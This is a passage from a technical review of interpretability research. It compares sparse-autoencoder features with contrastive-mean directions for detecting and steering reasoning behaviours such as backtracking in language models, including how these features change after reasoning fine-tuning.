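Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the share of tokens on which the feature was active predicted the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with a very low output score, kept the 50 best pairs for each site, and tuned the steering strength for each pair. On several sites, the features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, had done in *AxBench*. They still steered it less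 well than prompting did.

This supports the view that poor labels had held SAEs back, but it does not show that SAEs outperform contrastive means. Jørgensen and Hansen computed no contrastive means for the new tags and took most of their reference scores from Wu and colleagues, who had used different concepts. Prompting scores also rose, which suggests that tags such as "baseball" are easier targets than Neuronpedia's descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the 50 best pairs, so the dictionary determined which concepts were tested, whereas a researcher who wants to control backtracking cannot choose a concept to suit the dictionary.

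They also found that removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which conflicts with SAE-Steering's approach. Features chosen only for when they are active still steered well. For a topic such as baseball, a feature that detects the topic may also be good at making the model write about it. This may not hold for backtracking, because detecting a change of approach is quite different from making one.

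### What the directions do on mathematics problems

Xie compared the two kinds of direction on grade-school mathematics in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Xie contrasted prompts containing eight worked solutions with prompts containing none, aiming to make the models reason step by step, not reflect. The SAE feature ranked among the most active only when the worked solutions were present. Steering was strong for the first few tokens and then faded.

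The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with the last number in the output counted as the answer. It includes Xie's test of starting the output with the word that the steered model tended to write first.

| | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-2B**, no steering | 5.8 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| Contrastive mean | 12.1 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 40.3 |
| Starting with "If" | 15.1 | 43.9 | 54.8 | 38.9 |
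| SAE feature 15153 | 16.8 | 52.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 |
| Starting with "Since" | 16.4 | 53.0 | 66.8 | 42.7 |
| **Gemma-2-9B**, no steering | 22.3 | 72.7 | 80.2 | 64.7 |
| Contrastive mean | 53.4 | 70.5 | 79.7 | 54.5 |
| Starting with "First" | 53.9 | 69.0 | 79.2 | 55.6 |
| SAE feature 6782 | 49.1 | 73.6 | 82.1 | 68.6 |
| Starting with "to" | 48.7 | 73.5 | 81.6 | 67.5 |

The SAE feature did better in seven of the eight comparisons. However, its scores are within about one point of the single word's scores, and the contrastive mean's are within three points of them. The experiment therefore mostly shows that "Since" is a better opening than "If", and provides little evidence about which direction represents reasoning more accurately. The SAE scores in the paper's main results are also somewhat optimistic, because Xie tried several rates of fading and included the best scores from that search.

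Neither method was consistently better on formatting instructions. The contrastive mean made Gemma-2-9B produce valid JSON in 98% of cases, compared with 44% for the best single SAE feature. For text in capitals, the SAE feature succeeded in 82% of cases and the contrastive mean in 66%. A dictionary may well spread JSON's brackets, quotation marks and structure over several features.

For step-by-step reasoning, Xie also found a cosine similarity between the two directions of 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Gemma-2-9B. Two random directions in spaces of this size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the directions have something in common. But only 5% and 12% of the contrastive mean's squared length, as given by the squared cosine, lies along the SAE feature. If the contrastive mean were a sum of equally strong, perpendicular features, there would be about 20 of them in the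 smaller model and eight in the larger. The similarity does not show whether the remainder is useful or noise.

Li and colleagues tested both approaches on R1-Llama-8B. For each of 100 problems, they had GPT-4.1 write two versions of the solution, one as a verbal plan and one as bare calculation. Using OpenMOSS's traces-only SAE for layer 15, they looked for features whose average activation differed most between the versions, in either direction. This comparison excludes punctuation features, which are equally active in both. They then steered with one of the top features.

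Their second method needs no SAE. It averages the activations of each version and finds the direction along which the differences between paired versions are largest in absolute value. Differences that point in opposite directions add up here, whereas they would cancel in a plain contrastive mean.

On R1-Llama-8B, the SAE-free method matched the SAE feature on GSM8K at 85.7%. It led by 82.8% to 79.8% on the middle levels of MATH-500 and by 78.1% to 76.3% on high-school mathematics questions, but trailed by 83.0% to 83.4% on MathOAI. Overall, the SAE-free method solved about ten more problems out of 1,300, so the two methods performed about equally well. Both beat the unsteered model on all four sets.

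Those gains warrant some caution. Li and colleagues limited answers to between 2,500 and 3,500 tokens, while R1-Llama-8B writes about 3,900 per problem on MATH-500 when the limit allows. Many answers were probably cut short, so a direction could have raised the score just by helping the model finish in time. They also used their GSM8K test problems to choose features and settings. And because neither version of the solutions contained much doubt or checking, the experiment provides little evidence about reflection.

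### Labels, compute and tuning

Li and colleagues developed their SAE-free method because training an SAE for every layer of every model takes too much compute. Venhoff and colleagues ran at most 500,000 tokens of reasoning through each model, and the same run provided directions for several behaviours at every layer. Galichin and colleagues trained their SAE for a single layer on a billion tokens, at least 2,000 times as many. Using a public SAE avoids this training, but only for models and layers that already have one.

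A dictionary does not save much labelling either. In *AxBench*, each training example cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 needed for a contrastive mean cost less than one cent in total. SAE-Steering needs human annotation for its keywords, and GPT-4o then made 7,150 judgements to rank the candidates for R1-Llama-8B and 17,850 for Qwen3-8B. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts that already had tags, and their pipeline took up to 24 hours on one H100 for most sites.

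Both methods need a suitable steering strength. A contrastive mean also requires choosing a layer, while an SAE is limited to the layer it was trained on. SAE-Steering's search for a strength takes a lot of compute, because it can make up to 15 attempts on each validation response for every candidate feature. Once the direction and strength are fixed, the running times are nearly the same, since both methods add one vector per token. On 100 GPQA questions, Qwen3-8B took 329 seconds without steering, 353 with a contrastive mean and 357 with an SAE feature.

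A contrastive mean is the sensible first choice for studying a single behaviour in a model with no public SAE, and the results for backtracking give little reason to train a dictionary instead. A dictionary makes more sense for studying many behaviours, or when the researcher does not yet know which ones to label.

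## Do the features detect reflection, or only the words that accompany it?

In an ordinary reasoning trace, a feature for re-examining a step and a feature for the word "wait" are active in much the same places. Telling them apart requires texts in which either the word or the behaviour occurs without the other. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" expresses backtracking without its usual words, while "Please wait by the entrance" contains "wait" but no backtracking. A backtracking feature should activate on the first sentence but not the second.

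Ma and colleagues tested features in this way on a large scale, in work posted in January 2026 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML that year. None of the features they tested met all their requirements. This is strong evidence against a common way of finding "reasoning features", but weaker evidence about reflection, because few of the features may have been related to it.

### Why a sparsity penalty may favour the cue

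Ma and colleagues begin with a simplified model of why an SAE might learn the word instead of the behaviour. They write the activation during a piece of reasoning as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always present, such as "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies between passages, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$, and its average squared length is 1.

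They then give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions. Without a penalty, it would reconstruct $h$ exactly. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda$, the best code moves each coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is less than $\lambda/2$. This is the same shrinkage as in the toy example in the first section.

The cue loses only this fixed amount, however large $k$ is. The varied part suffers more the more thinly it is spread, because each of its coordinates has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. The theorem gives an upper limit on how much of its energy (its squared length) survives on average:

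$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k}\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $u$ is the shrinkage divided by the typical size of a coordinate. Suppose $\lambda/b = 0.2$, so every coordinate shrinks by $0.1b$, and suppose the cue is as strong as the varied part ($a = b$).

| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical coordinate | Energy kept, upper limit | Energy kept, exact | Cue energy kept |
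|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1b | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| 900 | 0.033b | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

The exact figures come from a formula in the proof. With 900 dimensions, the code contains almost nothing but the cue, even though the dictionary has a feature for every other direction.

The effect is weaker for TopK SAEs. With 50 active features and 900 dimensions, the upper limit in the corresponding theorem is 94%, and the actual share of energy kept works out to about 30%. The argument therefore applies better to Galichin and colleagues' SAE, which uses an L1 penalty, than to Fang and colleagues' TopK SAEs.

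A more basic problem is that the model assumes its conclusion in one respect, because the cue is the only thing all the passages share. If they also shared a direction for "an earlier step is under review", that direction would be just as constant as the cue, and the penalty would favour it equally. The theorem shows that sparse training favours whatever is constant, but not whether words are the only constant thing about reflection. Ma and colleagues present the theory as a motivation for their tests, not as a description of how real SAEs train.

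### Three requirements and 22 configurations

Ma and colleagues require three things of a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must stay inactive on text without reasoning that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider". And it must remain stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary and style but keeps the reasoning.

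To find candidates, they compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general English text. The reasoning texts came from s1K-1.1, which has traces by R1 and Google's Gemini for 1,000 hard mathematics problems, or from General Inquiry, a set of about 6,000 questions on many subjects with step-by-step answers. For each text, they recorded a feature's highest activation on any token. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages in units of the standard deviation $s$:

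$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If activations follow a normal distribution, a random reasoning text has a higher activation than a random Pile passage 56% of the time when $d$ is 0.2, and 71% of the time when it is 0.8.

They kept up to 100 features in each of 22 configurations. Fourteen of these test seven model layers on each of the two reasoning datasets. The layers are three each from Google's Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, and layer 19 of R1-Llama-8B, which uses the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. Six more configurations cover other models, and two use a different ranking. In R1-Llama-8B, the top 100 features had an average $d$ of 0.68 on s1K and 0.78 on General Inquiry, so they distinguished reasoning text from other text reasonably well.

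### Inserting the words into ordinary text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens and short phrases on which it was most active. They inserted a few of these into 64-token passages from the Pile, for example by placing three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or adding one three-token phrase. They tried eight such methods on 500 passages and compared the feature's activations with those on 500 unaltered passages. They based the feature's classification on the method with the largest effect.

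In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. The range widens slightly with the other configurations, from 43% in two of the Gemma 2 runs to 96% with one of the alternative rankings. The results for R1-Llama-8B are in the middle:

| Effect of inserting the tokens | s1K | General Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 46 | 25 |
| Medium | 12 | 14 |
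| Small | 19 | 20 |
| Negligible | 23 | 41 |

Of the 100 candidates, 77 and 59 responded, but only 46 and 25 responded strongly. A small effect is weak evidence that a feature detects words, because its activations with and without the inserted tokens still overlap almost completely.

Activation strength shows a similar gap between the average and the typical feature. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, inserting a few tokens into Pile passages raised the median activation of the s1K candidates from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the median of 144 on reasoning text. The average rose from 417 to 550, nearly matching the 558 on reasoning text, but a few very active features dominate that average.

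With 500 passages in each group, chance alone would rarely produce even a small effect. However, in the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared ways of inserting tokens, placing them at the start of the passage had the largest effect for 70% of the features. Some features might respond to any odd opening. Inserting a different feature's tokens would show how many do, but Ma and colleagues do not report a control with unrelated tokens.

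The test can also wrongly fail a real reflection feature. The word "Wait" is good evidence that an earlier statement is about to be reviewed, even on a web page about football. A feature that represents this expectation would activate there and fail the test. It should differ from a word detector in how long it stays active during a real re-check, but counting only the highest activation in each text discards that information.

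On the other hand, the test misses detectors of common words. If a passage already contains "I", adding another "I" barely changes the highest activation. General Inquiry candidates depended more on a few tokens than s1K candidates did. In R1-Llama-8B, 69 of them had over half their activation on 30 tokens, compared with 52 for s1K. Yet fewer of them responded to insertion in this comparison and in four of the other six, possibly because the passages already contained those tokens. A feature that doesn't respond to insertion may therefore still be a word detector.

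### Counterexamples from a language model

Ma and colleagues examined the remaining features with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. They took up to 20 per configuration, or 248 in the 14 main ones. Gemini saw each feature's top tokens and some texts on which it was active, and proposed a description of the pattern. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- passages without reasoning that fit the pattern, which counted if the feature reached at least half of its maximum on reasoning text;
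- paraphrases of reasoning texts on which the feature had been highly active, which counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini made up to ten rounds of five attempts at each kind, stopping once it had three successes of each. It then classified the feature. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor did any of the 126 that the team examined in the other eight configurations.

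The published examples for layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B include some clear failures. Feature 13167 activates on the phrase "First, I need to", whether the writer is analysing a question or catching their breath after running from the subway. Feature 444 is highly active on a text that subtracts 27 from 100, but is inactive on a paraphrase that works through the same subtraction, including the need to borrow, in simpler words.

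Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one that is supposed to contain no reasoning, someone checks their car tyres by looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre is low. That involves a plan and an inference, even if the subject is mundane. Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. Feature 491 responds to planning an answer, but one paraphrase only states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user wants. It contains no plan, so a true planning feature should not activate on it either.

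The features do not seem to have failed just because the test allowed 50 attempts of each kind, although that many attempts could turn up three failures in a feature that works nearly all the time. Ma and colleagues counted the rounds for 153 features, and three quarters were finished within two rounds, so at least three of the first ten attempts of each kind had found a failure. A better check on the test's strictness would be to run it on features that researchers already accept, such as one for a language or a topic. If many of those also failed, failing the test would mean much less.

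Gemini's verdicts were also less certain for R1-Llama-8B, the only model in the main experiments trained on R1's traces. Of all 248 verdicts, 236 were high-confidence, and seven of the other 12 were on the 40 features from R1-Llama-8B.

### Were any of them reflection features?

Ma and colleagues found their candidates by comparing reasoning text with general text, which differ in far more than reflection. A feature for mathematical notation or for the first person could rank near the top. ReasonScore, by contrast, compares parts of the same trace. Ma and colleagues used the SAE where Galichin and colleagues found their 46 features, but they do not report testing those features or say how many were among their candidates. Their results therefore cast doubt on the 46 features but do not show that those features detect only words.

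The short length of the texts is an even bigger limitation. Ma and colleagues cut every text to 64 tokens, which is often just enough for R1 to restate the problem. Reflection usually comes later, once there is a result to doubt. If they used the start of each trace, as their description of the datasets suggests, most of the reasoning texts contained no reflection, and a feature specific to reflection had little chance of ranking in the top 100. The 20 interpretations they publish in full are consistent with this. They describe planning phrases, pronouns, connectives and technical vocabulary, but not doubt, checking or a change of approach.

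Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to features that are supposed to represent only reasoning. Their results do not rule out features that respond to both a cue and the behaviour, or groups of features that represent reflection together. Features that respond to both may well be common. For example, a feature that is twice as active on "wait" during a real re-check as on "wait" in a web page would contain useful information about reflection but still fail the test.

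The experiments show that a large difference in activation between reasoning text and ordinary text is poor evidence for a reasoning feature. This applies directly to studies that choose features by that difference. ReasonScore starts from a list of words, so the features it selects also need evidence that they detect reasoning rather than just those words.

### Good reasoning, or a complete answer?

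The same problem arises when the labels come from rewards instead of words. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took responses a model produced during reinforcement learning and labelled 1,000 with high rewards as good reasoning and 1,000 with low rewards as bad. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, using only these responses, and looked for features that distinguished the two groups.

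The team obtained a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means perfect separation, after selecting the features that individually distinguished the groups and projecting them onto a two-dimensional map. With all the features, the score was 0.005. Choosing features because they separate two groups and then measuring the separation on the same data will produce a high score even if the features capture little of general value. The features of an SAE that OpenMOSS had trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups in this way, scoring 0.02 even after the team picked the 50 that differed most between the groups.

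Nagilla and colleagues then tested how well the text alone predicted the labels. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random good response above a random bad one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Information available to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, without answer and structure cues | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section, boxed answer | 0.70 |
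| Length only | 0.60 |

Of the good responses, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the bad ones. All of the good responses closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. Good responses were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. The team concludes that the features mostly track whether the response is complete.

Completeness clearly matters, but the table does not show that it is the main factor. Removing the answer cues barely affected the word-based classifier, so other vocabulary must also distinguish the groups. The 0.70 figure also has a spread of ±0.20, and these tests used the text, not the SAE. Showing that the features track completeness would require checking whether they still distinguish good from bad responses when all the responses have a boxed answer. The safer conclusion is that a simple text classifier can find most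 of the difference, so the features are not evidence that the model represents good reasoning.

This study is small, uses single runs, and concerns the quality of reasoning rather than reflection. But its control is easy to run and would also suit reflection features. If a list of words predicts the labels as well as a feature does, the feature's success on those labels cannot show that it detects anything more than those words. The labels that RISE used would probably fail this test, since simple keywords reproduced most of them.

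### What steering can add

A feature might respond mostly to words and still influence how the model reasons. Ma and colleagues ran a small test of this by amplifying the top three s1K candidates in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, using the same formula as Galichin and colleagues with a steering strength of 2.

| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
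| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in the abstract, and write in a lay summary for the conference that changing the features has little effect on benchmark performance. That is a fair description only of feature 578. With feature 1053 amplified, the model answered 27 of the 198 GPQA questions correctly instead of 75. That score is well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

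The experiment did not include a random direction of the same size for comparison, so the large drops are weak evidence about what the features do. Ma and colleagues present the experiment as supplementary and argue that benchmark scores under steering do not reliably show what a feature encodes.

Fang and colleagues provide the best evidence that steering with a feature does more than promote its keywords. They compared steering with directly raising the logits of each strategy's keywords. On AIME, raising the logits increased the target strategy in 41% of cases, compared with 76% for steering with SAE features. On GPQA, the figures were 49% and 87%. GPT-4o had helped select the features and was also one of the judges, but the AIME gap was still 35 percentage points (37% against 72%) when the team excluded it from judging.

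Averaging over both models and both benchmarks shows how much the gap depends on the strategy:

| Strategy | Keywords boosted | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Procedural planning | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Backtracking | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Multi-perspective verification | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Hypothesis reasoning | 0.52 | 0.66 |

The gap is smallest for hypothesis reasoning, where the keywords ("maybe", "suppose", "if") nearly amount to the strategy. For R1-Llama-8B on AIME, it was only 9 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. A model can write "earlier" or "back" without backtracking, and for that strategy the SAE feature was more than twice as successful.

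Fang and colleagues conclude that the features encode deeper strategy concepts. Their experiment rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a feature only triggers its four or five keywords. It is weaker evidence for anything deeper, because the team tuned the steering strength for each feature but does not report how much it boosted the keywords or whether it tried other amounts. A boost that is too small changes nothing, and one that is too large inserts a keyword where it makes no sense, as in "m=another value".

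The other weakness is the choice of layer. A last-layer feature shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary, so boosting a handful of keywords is not a comparable intervention. A fairer control would change every logit by the amount the feature directly adds. In the last layer, this would reproduce the feature's effect almost exactly, but in a middle layer it would be informative, because any remaining advantage of the feature would have to come from later layers processing it.

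Ma and colleagues tested which texts activate a feature, while Fang and colleagues tested what the model writes when they add its direction to the model's activations. A feature that responds only to a word can still be effective for producing the behaviour that follows the word. Using a feature to control backtracking therefore does not show that the feature detects backtracking.

### Backtracking without its usual words

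*Beyond Token Scale* comes closest to testing detection directly. Wang and colleagues trained several SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion tokens from the Pile and 65,536 features for each SAE. Two of them, BatchTopK and Temporal, take one token's activation as input at a time. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active features across a batch instead of for each token. Temporal is also trained to give neighbouring tokens similar features. A third SAE, Mean-Chunk, takes as input the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens.

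The team had DeepSeek V4 Pro write 500 passages for each of five patterns of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, which they define as revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. They used 400 passages per pattern to choose one feature for that pattern from each SAE. They set each feature's threshold so that at most 5% of ordinary Pile documents exceeded it. DeepSeek then wrote two new versions of each remaining passage. One kept the pattern but removed the words that usually go with it, and the other kept such words but removed the pattern.

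The backtracking feature from Mean-Chunk, an SAE trained on longer passages, detected 66% of the passages without the usual words. The features from both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%, so they depended almost entirely on wording, as Ma and colleagues would expect. The Mean-Chunk result also bears on their theory, because it suggests that descriptions of backtracking have something in common besides the cue, and that a sparse dictionary can learn it.

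A combined score for all five patterns is less impressive. It averages the share of passages detected without the words and the share correctly ignored when only the words are present. A feature that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss every real case and ignore every false one. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and Temporal 25.9%, which means that Temporal's feature was active much more often on the words alone than on the pattern without them. Three versions of Joint-Chunk, which takes averages as input like Mean-Chunk but is also trained to predict the neighbouring passage, scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, a modest improvement over a feature that is never active.

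The comparison also favours the SAEs that read longer passages. To write the test passages, the team looked up which tokens the two token-level SAEs responded to. It then kept those tokens out of the passages with the pattern and required them in the passages without it. Nobody similarly identified and removed whatever Mean-Chunk's feature responds to. That feature might respond to a theme, such as plans that go wrong, or to a habit of the language model that wrote all the passages. Counterexamples like those Gemini wrote for Ma and colleagues would be a natural next test.

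The scoring method also affected the results. A token-level feature counted as active if it exceeded the threshold on any token in a passage of several hundred words, so it had many chances to give a false alarm. When the team instead averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks, the share of words-only passages that its backtracking feature correctly ignored rose by 24 percentage points, but the share of original passages it missed rose by 31.

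Finally, all of these passages are stories and explanations that the model reads. A feature that recognises a description of someone changing their plan might not activate when a model abandons its own approach to an equation. Wang and colleagues used a base model and did not test the feature on reasoning traces. Their result shows that an SAE can learn to detect backtracking in text across different wordings, but not yet that it can detect a reasoning model's own backtracking.

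## Do these features appear only after reasoning training?

Llama-3.1-8B's pretraining text contained the word "wait", so a feature that only detects the word should exist even before the model is fine-tuned on R1's traces. A feature for re-examining its own reasoning, however, might appear only after reasoning training. Several groups have looked for such a difference by comparing dictionaries from before and after training.

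### Looking for the 46 features at each stage

Galichin and colleagues started with an SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations on general text from SlimPajama. They then trained it further in two rounds. One round switched the text to R1's traces, the other switched the model to R1-Llama-8B, and they tried both orders. Each round used 30% of the tokens needed to train an SAE from scratch.

The 46 reasoning features come from the team's main SAE, which they had trained separately. At each stage, they counted a feature as present if any decoder direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

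| What the dictionary was trained on | The 46 features | All 200 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, general text | 0% | 6% |
| Reasoning model, general text | 0% | 9% |
| Base model, R1's traces | 4% | 17% |
| Reasoning model, R1's traces (model changed first) | 51% | 73% |
| Reasoning model, R1's traces (text changed first) | 60% | 78% |

The team concludes that the features emerge only after reasoning fine-tuning, but a zero in this table is weak evidence that a model lacks them. The team found the 46 features in R1-Llama-8B, yet the second row shows that an SAE trained on that model's activations for general text contains none of them. Learning them would have done little to help the SAE reconstruct those activations. The base model's zero on general text could have the same cause.

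After one round of training on R1's traces, the dictionary contained 4% of the features for the base model and 51% for the reasoning model.

### Does this rule out word detectors?

An SAE trained on the base model's activations for R1's traces learned only two of the 46 features. Both models process the same "wait"s and "maybe"s in those traces, so if the features only responded to those words, the SAE should have learned many of them. This counts against the simplest lexical explanation, which token-insertion tests by Ma and colleagues had made plausible for many other features.

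Finding a feature only after reasoning training is weaker evidence against the possibility that it just makes the model write words such as "wait". R1-Llama-8B writes "wait" far more often than its base model does, so fine-tuning must have created or strengthened something that raises the word's probability. A feature that raises it could be new and still affect only wording.

Only two of the 46 matched, which ordinary variation between SAEs does not explain. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 30% matching rate for large SAEs trained from different random starts. At that rate, about 14 would have matched, and a result as low as two would be very unlikely.

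But a change in direction could explain this result. Suppose fine-tuning preserves a feature's old direction and adds a perpendicular component of the same length. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is then 0.71, and the feature counts as present. If the added component is 10% longer, the similarity is 0.67 and the feature counts as absent, even though the old direction is fully preserved. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that rotation can hide similar features and that they took the threshold from earlier work. They also give no figures for ordinary features, such as those for algebra. If those also rarely matched, the 4% would reflect a general shift between the models.

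Between 40% and 49% of the 46 features are missing even from the final dictionaries. The team suggests this is probably because they fine-tuned the SAE instead of training it from scratch. The 154 candidates that the team had rejected on inspection were easier to recover. About 83% of them appear at the end of the better route, and 21% already appear in the base model's dictionary for traces. The second figure is 25% of the first, compared with 7% for the 46 features. The 46 therefore seem more specific to the reasoning model, even allowing for how hard they are to recover.

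### What crosscoders classify as new

A crosscoder avoids having to match separate dictionaries, because researchers can compare the lengths of each feature's decoder directions for the base and tuned models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, use the ratio

$$r_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

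where the length is the sum of the absolute values of a direction's entries. A ratio near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, a ratio near 1 that only the tuned model has it, and a ratio near 0 that only the base model has it.

Troitskii and colleagues applied a similar measure to the 50 features promoting "wait" and the 50 suppressing it that they had found by crosscoder attribution. Both lists contain many features shared by the base and reasoning models, and none of the promoters is exclusive to the base model. More suppressors than promoters are exclusive to the reasoning model.

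The two methods define a shared feature differently, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the stage-wise one. The crosscoder ratio compares only the lengths of a feature's two directions, so it classifies the feature as shared if they are equally long, even if they are perpendicular. A cosine threshold of 0.7 would classify that feature as new. The studies also used different layers, 15 and 19.

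Troitskii and colleagues warn that the classification is imperfect. The sparsity penalty increases with the length of both directions, so if a concept is only weakly present in the base model, training can reduce the loss by shrinking its base direction to zero, and the feature then looks new. Some of the strongest suppressors are also labelled base-only, and some of these labels are probably wrong. The attribution score depends on a feature's direction in the reasoning model, which should be close to zero for a base-only feature, so such a feature should barely affect "wait".

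### A backtracking direction from the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a precursor of backtracking without a dictionary. They had GPT-4o mark where R1-Llama-8B backtracked in 300 of its own traces, and ran those traces through both R1-Llama-8B and its base model. For each model, they computed a contrastive-mean direction from the layer-10 activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, which is usually the start of the preceding sentence.

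The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. By the stage-wise rule, this backtracking direction would count as present in the base model, but with a threshold of 0.75 it would count as new.

Adding the base model's direction to R1-Llama-8B increased backtracking about as much as adding its own direction. Neither direction produced backtracking in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that fine-tuning connected to backtracking.

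These tests measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", a measure checked against GPT-4o and human judgements. The direction had a much larger effect than any of the controls, which included the average activation and directions for deduction and for setting up a problem. Random noise also produced noticeably more "wait" while the text stayed coherent, so it matters that most steering experiments on dictionary features lack random controls.

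The base model's direction does not directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers do, but they steer less well. The base model's direction is therefore unlikely to work simply by promoting those words, though this check does not account for how the layers after layer 10 process it.

The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking. It is active throughout much of a trace, sometimes without any backtracking, and R1-Llama-8B sometimes backtracks when the direction is inactive. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines.

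### How a new feature can depend on an old direction

Both findings can be true if fine-tuning changed how later layers use an existing signal. Suppose the base model has a direction at layer 10 that is active when a statement looks doubtful. This direction would help the model predict many kinds of text, such as an objection in a debate. Fine-tuning could then teach later layers to respond to it during reasoning by writing a new direction at layer 19 that leads the model to re-check the statement.

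An SAE at layer 19 would find the new direction only in the reasoning model, and only if the SAE was trained on text that included reasoning. Adding the old direction at layer 10 would cause re-checking in the reasoning model but not in the base model, whose later layers don't respond to it by re-checking. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study traces a path from the layer-10 direction to any of the 46 features.

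An SAE can also make an old direction look new when only its strength has changed. Suppose an L1 penalty sets any activation below 0.5 to zero. If a direction has a strength of 0.4 in the base model and 3 after fine-tuning, the SAE will learn a feature for it only after fine-tuning.

An SAE may never learn a feature for some directions. The sparsity penalty applies on every token where a feature is active, which discourages features that are active almost everywhere. The direction that Ward and colleagues found could therefore be missing from the dictionaries of both models.

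### Distillation and reinforcement learning

R1-Llama-8B is a distilled model, so it may have acquired more new features than a model trained by reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues tested this by training two versions each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. Every version shared most of its features with its base model. Imitation produced many features with a ratio above 0.8 and removed some of the base model's features, while reinforcement learning did little of either. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The stage-wise result for R1-Llama-8B may therefore not apply to models such as R1-Zero.

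Shi and colleagues also identified features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on general-knowledge questions that it answered correctly but the base model got wrong. Amplifying these features in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the test. The team infers that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. But the test included only questions the base model had got wrong, so changing its answers could not lower the score. Random guessing among four options would correct 25%, and the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features.

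Venhoff and colleagues tested whether steering could make base models reason like their reasoning-trained counterparts. The base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever the two predict different next tokens, the sentence-level dictionary from the reasoning model selects a category, such as planning or verifying a step. A vector for that category then steers the base model.

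This recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The team reports 11% for four distilled models. With the vectors for R1-Llama-8B, its base model improved only from 32.3% to 33.1% on MATH-500 and did worse on two other tests. The reasoning model scored 94.0% on MATH-500. In an earlier version of the paper, the team reported a 37% recovery for the same pair on grade-school problems, so the result depends heavily on the procedure.

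The directions matter, because random vectors of the same size made two of the base models worse than no steering. However, the team had trained the vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens, and also used the reasoning model to decide when to apply them. The success with reinforcement learning shows that a base model can carry out these steps when steered at the right moments, but not that a dictionary of the base model would contain a feature for each step. The failure with Llama is also inconclusive, since the team accepts that better vectors might have worked.

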